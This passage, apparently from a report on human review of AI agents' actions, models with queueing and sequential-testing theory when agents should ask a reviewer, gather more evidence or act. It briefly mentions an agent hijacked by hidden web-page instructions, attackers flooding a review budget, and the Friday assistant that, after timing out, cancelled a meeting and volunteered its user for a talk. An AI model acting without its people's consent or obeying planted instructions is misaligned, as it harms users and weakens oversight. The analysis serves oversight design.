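which is close to S(x) / x if tasks are much shorter than τ. The best release point is the x that makes this cycle shortest. A low x means long pauses, while a high x can mean slow work. Savla and Frazzoli prove that a simple rule achieves the highest rate that any policy could sustain: release the next task only when x is at or below a fixed threshold.

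The following table applies the rule to invented review times, with τ set to one hour.

| Release a request when recent utilisation falls to | Time per review | Pause after it | Reviews in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 68 |
| 80% | 5.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 72 |
| 90% | 6.6 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 66 |
| 100% (no pauses) | 8.6 minutes | none | 56 |

A reviewer who pauses for just over a minute after each review completes over a quarter more reviews than one who never pauses. If the reviewer in the running example behaved like this, they could never answer all 77 requests a day that the queueing calculation allowed. Leaving a fifth of the new capacity free allows 58 requests a day, which raises the escalation threshold from 2.5% to about 3.4%.

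Reviewers may not choose to hold back requests while others are waiting, because doing so looks wasteful. *One at a Time?* (2026) studied how many cases people take from a shared pool in an emergency department, and found a bias towards strategies that increase their own workload in the short term even though these may reduce performance later. It also cites experiments in which people made systematic mistakes with queues. In one, participants who could see an intensive-care unit's occupancy admitted fewer patients than the best policy would have. These results favour letting software release the requests, at least if overwork slows reviewers.

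### Is there a best level of workload?

Models of this kind often assume that people work best when they are moderately busy, so that performance plotted against workload forms an inverted U. The usual support for this assumption is the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 experiment on mice. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained the mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with moderate shocks. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks worked better, and the results in that condition did not form an inverted U. Psychologists later extended the finding from shocks and learning to arousal and performance in general, but the original experiment did not involve workload.

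The curve is also hard to refute because, unless researchers measure arousal separately, they can explain any poor result by saying that people's arousal was too low or too high.

Each side of the curve has separate support, however. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which people lost awareness under a heavy load, because tasks competed for their attention, and under a light load, because they became bored or complacent. They also cite several studies in which performance was significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Their own experiment supports only the overload side, since unnoticed problems caused a larger share of the waiting in the busier session. None of this establishes a smooth curve whose peak is in the same place for every person and task.

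In this dispute, only the slowdown from overwork matters to Savla and Frazzoli's rule; whether idle people are slow has no effect on the best release point. On the side of the curve where a busier person works faster, raising the release point shortens both the task and the pause per task, so the best release point can never lie there. Boredom could still matter because a bored reviewer may miss more incidents, but the model has no term for mistakes.

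Overworked reviewers may hurry instead of slowing down, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Pauses would not increase the number of reviews that hurried reviewers complete, though they might improve the catch rate. An operator can tell which is happening by comparing review times on busy and quiet days. If reviews get shorter as the queue grows, the problem is more likely to be that reviewers are checking less carefully than that they are working more slowly.

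### How long should each decision take?

A reviewer with too many requests can give each one less time or ignore some of them. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, showed that the better choice depends on how the value of a decision grows with the time spent on it. They assumed an S-shaped curve, on which the first few seconds achieve almost nothing, the next few achieve a great deal, and further time adds little. In their example, the expected reward for spending t seconds on a task is

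1 / (1 + e^(5 − t)).

An operator has ten tasks and 30 seconds. The best policy is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. The formula gives the following totals for this policy and three alternatives.

| Tasks attended to | Seconds each | Total expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.98 |

Dividing the time equally among all ten tasks earns less than a third of the best total reward, but attending to five tasks instead of four makes almost no difference. When new tasks keep arriving and each one incurs a penalty for every second it waits in the queue, the operator gains most when tasks arrive at a rate that keeps about one in the queue. More waiting tasks would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

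The same reasoning applies to the running example at its original threshold of 1%, which produced 165 requests a day, or about 2.9 minutes each for one reviewer. Suppose the catch rate follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 69% after 2.9 minutes and 99% after five. Reviewing all 165 requests would then stop 5.8 incidents a day, while spending five minutes on each of the riskiest 96 would stop 7.4. This comparison leaves out any saving from shorter queues.

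This conclusion depends on the S shape. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the first minute of checking is the most productive, so brief checks are worthwhile in their model. The S shape seems more plausible when a reviewer has to work out what an agent was doing before judging its next step than when a dangerous command is recognisable at a glance. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that a dropped task earns nothing, but when a review request is dropped, the system must still either take or refuse the action.

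### From steering vehicles to judging actions

Reviewing an agent's action takes much longer than most of the tasks in this research. A glance at a dial lasts less than a second, and the drone operators needed an average of 82 seconds for each problem. A review in the running example takes five minutes, and part of that time is probably spent recalling what the agent was asked to do. Cummings and Mitchell regarded this reorientation as time lost to switching between drones, but they could not measure it because they could not tell from the operators' mouse movements when it ended. Reorientation probably takes longer for a person who moves between one agent's sales report and another's checkout page than for one who moves between four identical drones. The drone sessions lasted only half an hour, so they provide no evidence about a reviewer in the seventh hour of a working day.

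Expertise differs too. The people in the Link trainer and the drone experiment worked with a fixed set of instruments or controls, so they could learn what each one normally looked like. A reviewer of coding agents may get a database migration followed by a change to a payment form. They might need only a minute for either if they know the code well, but might learn little in ten minutes if they don't, and a single service rate for "the reviewer" leaves out this difference.

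The biggest difference is that a drone operator sees the drone turn after a command and can correct a mistake, while a reviewer approves an action once and may be unable to correct it if it deletes something valuable. Waiting is less of a problem for an agent that has stopped to ask, because it does no harm in the meantime, whereas a neglected drone may fly into danger.

Fan-out fits the reviewer's job badly because it is calculated as if every interaction succeeds, so it has no equivalent of the catch rate. If the reviewer of the coding agents spent 2.5 minutes on each request instead of five, fan-out would rise from 12 to 23, even if the reviewer had started approving everything unread. An operator who uses fan-out to decide how many agents to assign to a person should first set the review time to a length known to catch incidents.

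The 70% limit on utilisation is the easiest finding to apply, although it comes from research on people controlling vehicles. In the running example, with reviews that always average five minutes, the limit allows 67 requests a day instead of 77. The threshold rises from 2.5% to 2.9%, and the combined loss from reviews and missed incidents increases by about 16 units a day. But the average wait falls from 20 minutes to 12, and the reviewer has more time to notice requests and to recover from a busy spell. The added loss is modest by comparison if overload affects reviewers as it did drone operators. Whoever runs the system can relax the limit if review times and catch rates hold steady above it.

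## When should the system gather more evidence before asking?

A system that is unsure about an action can often gather more evidence on its own before deciding whether to act or ask. Before deleting old branches, an agent can look up when someone last changed each one and whether the main branch already contains the work. A monitor can run an unfamiliar command in an isolated copy of the system and see what changes. Each check takes computing time and delays the task, but it uses none of the reviewer's attention.

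After every check, the system must decide again whether to act, ask or keep checking. This is a problem in *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of deciding when to act and when to keep waiting or gathering evidence.

### What one more check is worth

A check is useful only if its result could change what the system does. Suppose a check flags 75% of incidents and 25% of harmless actions. A flag then multiplies the odds of an incident by three, and a clear result divides them by three. In the running example, a request counts as a loss of 2.5 units, including the value of the reviewer's attention, so without a check the system should ask once the risk reaches 2.5%.

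The check is wasted when its result wouldn't change what the system does. If an action's risk is 0.5%, a flag raises it only to 1.5%, and the system would still act. If the risk is 10%, a clear result lowers it only to 3.6%, and the system would still ask for review.

In between, the system can run the check, ask if it flags the action and act if it doesn't. For an action with risk q, the expected cost of this plan, before paying for the check, is

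2.5 × (0.25 + 0.5q) + 100 × 0.25q.

The expected cost of checking first is the cost of a request times the probability of a flag, plus the expected loss from incidents that the check fails to flag. At a risk of 2.5%, acting and asking each cost 2.5 units, while checking first costs about 1.3. The check is therefore worth running even if its own cost equals six minutes of the reviewer's time.

The table gives the range of risks in which a check costing 0.25 units is worthwhile, if the system can run only one.

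| Cost of a request | Without a check, ask from | Check first between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (idle reviewer) | 1% | 0.7% and 2.0% |
| 2.5 units | 2.5% | 1.2% and 6.2% |
| 5 units (long backlog) | 5% | 2.1% and 12.7% |

The range widens as the reviewer gets busier, because a clear result then saves a more expensive request.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on the similar problem of how many items from a factory batch an inspector has to test before accepting or rejecting it. In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the inspector multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit, so the number of items tested is not fixed in advance.

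Suppose an action starts at the base rate of 1%, and the system can run several independent checks of the kind described above. One flag and one clear result cancel out, so only net flags (flags minus clear results) matter.

| Net flags | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 | 45% |

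With a threshold of 2.5%, one net flag is enough for the system to ask. If a busier queue raises the threshold to 5%, the system needs two. If the threshold rose again to 8%, two would still be enough. When each flag changes the system's estimate this much, a small change in the threshold can have a large effect or none.

Wald set the limits from the error rates the inspector would accept. If α is the share of harmless actions the system may escalate and β is the share of incidents it may miss, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β) / α and the lower limit β / (1 − α). He and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

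An operator who knows the losses involved can instead choose the limits that minimise their total. The table covers 1,000 actions, ten of which are incidents, and these checks are the only evidence. Each check adds 0.25 units of loss, and each request always adds 2.5 units because other work keeps the reviewer busy.

| Act after | Ask after | Requests | Incidents escalated | Checks | Total cost |
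|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 net clear result | 1 net flag | 255 | 75% | 1,000 | 1,138 |
| 1 net clear result | 2 net flags | 83 | 69% | 1,545 | 902 |
| 1 net clear result | 3 net flags | 32 | 68% | 1,816 | 858 |
| 1 net clear result | 4 net flags | 15 | 67% | 1,945 | 854 |
| 2 net clear results | 4 net flags | 20 | 89% | 3,896 | 1,133 |

Waiting for four net flags instead of one cuts requests from 255 to 15 but lowers the share of incidents escalated only from 75% to 67%. Most of the missed incidents pass the first check, so a stricter rule for asking doesn't affect those. To catch more of them, the system would have to keep checking after a clear result, as in the last row. The extra checking isn't worthwhile here, but it would be if each check cost 0.05 units.

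The rule with the lowest overall loss asks only when the risk reaches 45%, far above the 2.5% break-even point that applies when the system must choose between acting and asking. While another check is available at a tenth of the burden of a request, letting checks clear the harmless actions reduces that loss. Once the useful checks run out, the threshold returns to 2.5%.

In practice, the gains from repeated checks run out quickly, because the calculation assumes that each check makes its mistakes independently. A model that reads the same command four times will probably misjudge it the same way each time. If the second flag only repeats the first, the risk stays at 2.9% instead of rising to 8.3%. Running the command in an isolated copy of the environment would provide more evidence than reading its text again.

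### The reviewer as a source of evidence

Human review is also a check, more accurate than an AI judge but more expensive. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test to use either one. The test is for choosing between two possible values for the rate of a fault, such as whether 10% or 20% of an AI system's answers break a rule. Each answer can be checked by an AI judge, a person, or the AI judge followed by a person. Testing stops when the combined likelihood ratio reaches either limit. If the answers run out first, a conventional test is used instead.

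In the simulations, the AI judge was right 80% of the time, the person was always right, and the probability of each kind of wrong conclusion could be at most 1%. Collecting an answer and getting an AI judgment each cost 1 unit.

| Cost of a human judgment | Saving over the cheaper of "only people" and "only AI" |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | None |

The best policy used people for almost everything when they were cheap and relied on the AI judge when they were very expensive. Combining the two helped only at intermediate costs, where the savings come from choosing which AI judgments to verify. With these numbers, a human judgment provides on average five to seven times as much evidence after the AI judge has reported a fault as after it has reported none. Most answers with no reported fault are fine, so having a person confirm this adds little evidence.

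These results concern the fault rate in a whole population, so they help measure the base rate but do not determine whether a particular action needs review. Suppose an operator wants to know whether the base rate is 0.1% or 1%, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. Even with perfect reviewers, any such test needs at least about 320 reviews on average if the true rate is 1%, and about 670 if it is 0.1%. At 96 reviews a day, that takes one person between three and seven days. AI judgments could reduce the number of human reviews, but only if the operator knows how often the AI judge is wrong. Ham and colleagues also give a version of their test for an untried AI judge, which begins with a pilot sample that both people and the judge label.

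### Trouble that begins partway through

Wald's test assumes that the thing being inspected is good or bad from the start. But an agent that works for several hours may begin well and then go wrong, for example if it reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them from then on. The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this version of the problem in the early 1960s.

In place of a base rate, it has a *hazard rate*, r, which is the probability that trouble begins at the next step if it has not begun already. At each step the system updates the odds that trouble has begun:

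new odds = (old odds + r) / (1 − r) × likelihood ratio of the latest check.

The system incurs a fixed penalty for a false alarm and a further penalty for every step on which trouble continues undetected. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability of trouble reaches a fixed threshold. That threshold depends on both penalties, the hazard rate and the quality of the checks, and usually has to be calculated numerically.

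The table shows how the probability rises when a series of flags follows a long run of clear results. The checks are the same as before.

| Flags in a row | Hazard rate 0.1% | Hazard rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 35% |
| 4 | 14% | 63% |

With a threshold of 10%, the system asks for review after four flags if the hazard rate is 0.1%, but after two if it is 1%. The hazard rate therefore affects how much evidence the system needs in much the same way as the base rate did for single actions.

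The probability never falls below 0.05% or 0.5%, however many clear results come in, because trouble could begin at the next step. Wald's test has no such minimum, so a long run of clear results would make it almost impossible to stop an agent that later misbehaved. For example, if a system started at 1% and used Wald's calculation for a whole session, ten clear results would lower the probability so far that it would take 13 flags in a row to reach 10%.

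Operators rarely know the hazard rate. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, works without it. With these checks, the system keeps a count that goes up by one for each flag and down by one for each clear result, but never below zero. When the count reaches a limit, the system asks for human review and resets the count to zero.

| Limit | Checks between false alarms, on average | Checks until it detects trouble, on average |
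|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 72 | 5 |
| 4 | 232 | 7 |
| 5 | 716 | 9 |

Raising the limit by one cuts the rate of false alarms by at least two-thirds and delays detection by about two checks. Suppose each request counts as a loss of 2.5 units and each step of undetected trouble as a loss of 10. If trouble begins about once in 1,000 steps, a limit of four minimizes the total loss, at roughly 81 units per 1,000 steps. If it begins ten times as often, the best limit is two. An operator therefore needs a rough idea of how common trouble is, but the estimate need not be precise, because limits of three and four differ by only about 4 units.

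### A fixed number of requests

If a user allows an agent only one interruption per session, the agent has to consider whether a riskier action is likely to come up later. If it asks now, it can't ask about that action, but if it waits too long, the session ends before it has asked at all.

Suppose each action's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the agent sees one action at a time, and it cannot go back to an earlier one. Every incident does the same damage, so the agent should try to use its request on the riskiest action.

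If only one action remains after the current one, saving the request is worth 0.5, the average risk of that last action. The agent should therefore ask now if the current risk is above 0.5.

With two actions still to come, the agent can use its request on the first if that action's risk is above 0.5, and otherwise on the second. The first action's risk is above 0.5 half the time, and it then averages 0.75. The other half of the time, the agent uses the request on the second action, whose risk averages 0.5. The expected value of keeping the request is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

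In general, let V(n) be the value of having one request left with n actions still to come. When the next of n + 1 actions arrives, the agent takes the larger of its risk, x, and V(n). The average of that larger value is

V(n + 1) = V(n) × V(n) + (1 − V(n)²) / 2 = (1 + V(n)²) / 2.

The first term covers risks below V(n), which occur with probability V(n) and leave the agent with a value of V(n). The second term covers risks above V(n). The threshold for the current action is V(n) because asking gives up that value.

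A request is worth less when the agent has two left than when it has only one, because using one still leaves the other. In that case, a request's value is how much more the agent would achieve over the remaining actions with two requests than with one.

| Actions still to come | Threshold with one request left | Threshold with two requests left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
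| 3 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.579 |

These thresholds play the same role as the price of attention, but they come from a limit on the number of requests rather than from a queue. They fall as the session nears its end, because an unused request is worth nothing afterwards.

Most real risks are close to zero rather than spread evenly, but the same reasoning applies to any distribution. In the running example, 77 requests for 1,000 actions gave a threshold of 2.5%. If 200 actions remain and the system has 20 requests left, the threshold should fall to about 1.9%. If it has only 10 left, the threshold should rise to about 4%. A system that keeps the same threshold all day may run out of requests early and let a very dangerous action through in the evening.

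An attacker could use up a budget with suspicious but harmless actions, just as they could flood a queue. Once the requests are gone, the agent should therefore refuse any action above some high risk. A budget also makes little sense on a day with nothing suspicious, because under the rule the agent uses its last request on the last action, even if that action's risk is tiny. Adding the cost of a review fixes this, because the agent should then never ask when the risk is below c / (h × L), even if requests remain.

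### When the checks delay other cases

The calculations so far assume that the system's checks delay nobody. That is not true if many agents share the isolated environment in which a monitor tests commands, or if the reviewer does the checking. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments* describes the same problem in hospitals, where a triage nurse can order another test to improve a diagnosis but makes the other patients wait longer.

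Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out when a diagnostician should stop testing one customer as others arrive and wait. The diagnostician runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer to find out which of two types they are. As in Wald's test, the best rule is to continue while the probability that the customer is of a given type lies within some interval. But here the interval depends on how many customers are waiting and how many tests the diagnostician has already run. It shrinks as the queue grows and, under some further conditions, with each test.

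The earlier finding that a busy reviewer makes checks worthwhile over a wider range of risks applies to automatic checks, because they save the reviewer's time. Checks that the reviewer carries out use that time, so they become less worthwhile when the reviewer is busy. A long queue is therefore a reason for the system to investigate more before it asks and for the reviewer to investigate less afterwards.

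Alizamir and colleagues also found that congestion makes the decision to stop testing depend on the base rate, which otherwise sets only the starting probability. With a queue, the interval is narrower when customers are hard to classify beforehand, which is when the base rate is close to the point where the diagnostician would be indifferent between the two types. This is probably because the people waiting will then need more tests too, so the time spent on the current customer is more valuable.

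The diagnostician should also sometimes decide against the test results. In the running example, an action with a 0.5% risk still has only a 1.5% risk after a flag. A reviewer with time to spare might run a second test before approving it, but when the queue is long, approving it straight away can be the right choice. That decision would look negligent if the action later did harm, so an operator who wants reviewers to make it should say so in advance.

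People adjust too little to the length of the queue when they decide for themselves when to stop testing. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped testing too soon when few people were waiting, although gathering more information would have delayed few people. When many were waiting, participants were too slow to give a diagnosis without a test or before a running test had finished. Their diagnoses were less accurate, and their delays worse, than under the best policy.

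The participants made opposite mistakes in the two conditions, so telling reviewers to be quicker, or more thorough, would correct one mistake and worsen the other. Software that suggests a time limit based on the current backlog could correct both, though this has yet to be shown with people who review agents' actions.

### Searching while a question waits

An agent can send a question and keep looking for the answer, whereas in the cases discussed so far, asking ended the system's own investigation. Wang and colleagues model an agent that lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

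Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

p × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k).

In the paper's numerical example, p is 0.6 and s is 0.5. A search's chance of success starts at 30%, then falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and about 2% after five. Each search costs 0.1 units, each period of delay costs 1 unit, and the manager is available in half of all periods. The agent incurs an interruption cost when it sends a question, and a further cost of 1 unit for the manager's time only if the manager answers.

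Suppose the agent has nothing else to do. Once it has sent the question, a successful search saves the 1 unit for the answer and an average wait of two periods, or 3 units in all. The next search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success times 3 exceeds 0.1. That product is 0.13 after four failures and 0.07 after five, so the agent stops searching after the fifth failure.

The agent can avoid interrupting a reviewer by searching for the answer before it asks. How long it should search depends on how much the interruption would disrupt the reviewer's work.

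| Cost of an interruption | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 to 3.1 | 1 |
| 3.1 to 6.0 | 2 |
| 6.0 to 11.7 | 3 |
| 11.7 to 23.0 | 4 |
| 23.0 to 46.1 | 5 |
| 46.1 to 93.1 | 6 |

The agent therefore has two thresholds, one for asking and one for stopping the search, and either can be higher. If the penalty for interrupting a reviewer is small, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 60 units, it should search six times before asking, even though an agent that had already asked would stop after five.

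One might expect an agent with other work to do to put off its question, since it can keep busy in the meantime. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose a single search is enough to establish whether the answer is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. An interruption costs 1 unit, and the other costs are unchanged. The model gives these average costs:

| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
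|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, but no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search first, because it would otherwise spend the period waiting. If it has other work, it should ask first, because a search would delay that work. When the manager is available, the agent can work while it waits for the answer. When the manager is unavailable, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

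The last row shows why it matters that the agent can withdraw a question. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent could no longer find the answer itself, so it would do better to search first. When it can withdraw the question, it does better to ask first, but the manager has to answer more often. If the agent searches first, the manager answers only when the search fails, which happens 50% of the time. If it asks first, the manager answers 75% of the time: straight away in the half of cases when they are available, and later in another quarter.

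The saving in this example is only 0.05 units, and the order reverses only for some values of p. With these costs, other work makes the agent ask sooner if p is between 0.42 and 0.525, and the option to withdraw a question makes it ask sooner if p is between about 0.37 and 0.525. These effects are more common when the agent can search repeatedly. With repeated searching, across the settings that Wang and colleagues examined, an extra period of work raised the average number of human answers in at least 88% of cases. The option to withdraw a question lowered the cost in every case and also led to more answers in 19% to 40% of them.

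An operator who judges agents by how rarely they ask could therefore penalise the ones that use people's time well. But the results depend on the assumptions that every successful search finds the right answer and that the agent never acts on a guess. A real agent may find a delivery limit from an old order and not notice that it is out of date. Because a search result may be wrong, the agent has to treat it as evidence and weigh that risk before withdrawing its question. The calculation also leaves out everyone else who needs the manager, and an early question that helps one agent can delay the answer to another agent's question.

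## Which request should be answered first, and what should happen while others wait?

Several requests are often open at once, and the reviewer can answer only one at a time. Answering them in order of arrival is simple and looks fair, but it can hold up an urgent request behind a long review that could have waited.

### Cost of delay per minute of review

Suppose two requests are open. One is a database migration that takes 20 minutes to review and loses 3 units an hour until the review is finished. The other is a small fix that takes 2 minutes to review and loses 1 unit an hour.

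| Order | Loss on the migration | Loss on the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration first | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| Fix first | 1.10 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The reviewer should take the fix first, although delaying it does only a third as much harm per hour as delaying the migration. Reviewing the fix first holds up the migration by 2 minutes, which loses 0.1 units, while reviewing the migration first would hold up the fix by 20 minutes and lose 0.33 units. In general, the reviewer should start with the request that has the highest harm per hour of delay divided by review time.

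This is Smith's rule, from 1956. When requests arrive at random, the counterpart is the cμ rule, where c is the loss per hour of delay (not the cost of a review) and μ is the number of such requests the reviewer could handle per hour. Both rules assume that losses grow at a steady rate, that switching between requests takes no time, and that every request stays open until the reviewer answers it.

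Answering the most time-sensitive requests first can greatly reduce the loss from waiting without any extra reviewing. In the running example, with 77 requests a day, the average wait is 20 minutes. Suppose that for one request in five, each hour of waiting causes ten times as much loss as it does for the others. If those requests go first, they wait about 5 minutes and the rest wait about 24. The average wait is still 20 minutes, but the total loss falls by almost half.

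Neither rule uses the probability of an incident. An agent that has stopped to ask does no harm while it waits, so the riskiest request is not necessarily the most urgent. Ranking by risk makes sense for security analysts who work down a list until their time runs out, because they never see the alerts at the bottom.

### When a waiting agent may find its own answer

If agents keep searching while they wait, we can't assume that every request stays open. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this case, no score calculated from each task alone will always rank the right question first. Their proof uses three tasks, each missing one piece of information.

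| Task | Loss per period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person can answer one question per period. An agent waiting for an answer can search for it, and one search is enough to show whether the agent can find it. A search costs 0.01 units, while asking and answering a question together cost 0.1 units. All answers take the same amount of time, so Smith's rule puts A first.

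With only A and B, that is correct, because answering A first has the lower expected cost. If the person answers A while B's search runs, the first period costs 5.11 units: 5 for delay, 0.1 for the question and 0.01 for the search. B's search fails 90% of the time, and B then costs another 1.1, so the expected total is 6.10. If the person answers B while A's search runs, the first period costs the same, but A's search fails 25% of the time and A then costs another 4.1, so the expected total is 6.135.

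Adding C reverses the order:

| Answered first | A and B only | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A, while B searches | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B, while A searches | 6.135 | 7.360 |

C always needs the person. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will then both be waiting for the person. If the person answers B first, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C.

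Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks like these and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two clearly deserved priority. The third task reversed that order in 2.0% of the sets kept, and the reversal changed which question the best policy answered first in only 0.8% of the sets. A simple ranking will therefore usually give the right choice among three tasks of this kind.

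### A price for each pair of tasks

An exact solution for many tasks takes too long to compute, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. They define the *pairwise price of shared attention* as the extra cost when two tasks share one person instead of having one each:

price(i, j) = cost of i and j together − cost of i alone − cost of j alone.

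The loss is 4.1 units with A alone, 1.1 with B alone, and 6.1 with both, which is 0.9 more than the sum of the separate losses. If neither agent can find its own answer or do other work, this extra loss is the smaller of the two tasks' losses per period of delay, multiplied by the average number of periods until the person is available, because the less urgent task waits that much longer.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the cost of each task on its own and the extra cost that each pair of tasks creates. In each period it compares plans for which question to send, which one the person should answer and what each agent should do meanwhile, and chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. In the three-task example, it correctly has the person answer B first, because any answer leaves at most two open questions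 and the estimate is exact for two.

The policy is optimal when at most two questions are unresolved. If no search can succeed, its total loss is at most twice the minimum. When searches can still succeed, there is no general guarantee. A bound can be computed for each case, but that takes about as much work as solving the problem exactly.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial portfolios of three or four tasks, small enough for them to calculate the optimum.

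| Policy | Average excess over the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| The same with all prices set to zero | 1.24% | 21% |
| Never search; ask about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Never search; ask in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

The policy saved 18% to 31% on average compared with the last three rules, but most of that came from weighing searching against asking within each task. It saved only 1.1% compared with the version without prices. The prices matter more when many tasks share one person, and with 48 tasks the saving over that version rose to 12%. Without prices, an agent ignores that finding its own answer frees the person for other tasks, so it searches too little.

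The policy also needs good estimates of how often the person is available. When the assumed availability was 20 percentage points too low, the policy did slightly worse on average than the version without prices.

In another test, language-model agents chose suppliers for purchases that were missing a delivery deadline, and a script played the manager. When the manager was available in a quarter of periods and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11% less than the version without prices. This saving was close to the 9% the model predicted, but it varied widely across the ten portfolios. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the two versions cost the same.

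The agents made no mistakes and recognised every document that settled the question, so the test shows how well the policy schedules questions when its assumptions hold.

### Ranking robots by an index

A score for each task can still work well. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied delivery robots that travel through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck. A few operators can each help one robot at a time, whether or not it is stuck.

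They rank the robots by the *Whittle index*. Suppose an operator's time had a price. A robot's index is the price at which helping it and not helping it would be equally good. At any lower price, helping would be better. The operators help the robots with the highest indices, as long as those are positive.

The index makes sense only if raising the penalty for giving help never turns a robot that should be left alone into one that should be helped. Dahiya and colleagues give conditions that guarantee this. For example, when an operator has to reset a stuck robot before it can continue, faults must not be too common and the operator's chance of fixing them must not be too small.

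Dahiya and colleagues assume that the robots affect one another only by competing for operators. This makes the index workable because each robot's index can be calculated separately, and adding a robot does not change the others' indices. They also assume that a stuck robot stays stuck until someone helps it, whereas the agent with task A could resolve its own question while waiting.

The index is easy to calculate when tasks are independent, as A, B and C are, but it is not necessarily optimal. It would be optimal if the number of operators in use had to stay within the limit only on average over time, because a single fixed value for their time would then be enough. With one reviewer and three tasks, the limit applies in every period, and the value of the reviewer's time depends on which other tasks are waiting. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy's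 penalty was at most 1.13 times the minimum possible. With larger groups, where the optimum was too hard to compute, the index policy did better than several simpler rules, the worst of which was to help stuck robots at random.

### Taking a decision back

A reviewer may be in a meeting or asleep, so a system also needs a plan for requests that get no answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from a system their research group used daily in the second half of 2000. Each user had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Its hardest decision was whether to tell the other attendees that its user would be late.

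The first version of Friday handed some decisions to its user and waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

They replaced the time limit with a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time for an answer, and make the decision itself if none came. For a small meeting with the user in the office, their model gave these values:

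| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 |
| Ask, then take the decision back | 41.9 |

The agent should plan to stop waiting and make the decision itself if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting indefinitely exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. Suppose a reviewer's decision is worth 4 units more than the agent's own, and each minute of waiting loses 0.1 units. Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer in that minute is above 2.5%.

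A reviewer who answers after five minutes on average has about an 18% chance of answering in any given minute, so the agent should keep waiting. For a reviewer who takes an hour on average, the chance is 1.7%, so the agent should not wait at all. These averages match the response times in the Friday system for users at their desks and users with handheld devices, respectively. If the agent is at first 90% sure that the reviewer is at their desk, each minute without an answer makes that less likely, and the agent should take the decision back after about 29 minutes.

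Postponing the deadline is worthwhile if the harm it prevents during the wait outweighs the effort of arranging it. Scerri and colleagues found that postponing helped most when the chance of a response was moderate. Extra time is unnecessary if the person answers quickly and of little use if they are unlikely to answer at all.

The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings for about ten people and, according to its designers, never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the designers were also the users and had chosen the penalties themselves. Users could also forbid particular actions, and some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime.

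### Requests that expire

Suppose every request in the running example expires if the reviewer has not started on it within 30 minutes. If the reviewer answers requests in order of arrival, about 6% expire at 77 requests a day and about 42% expire at 165 a day.

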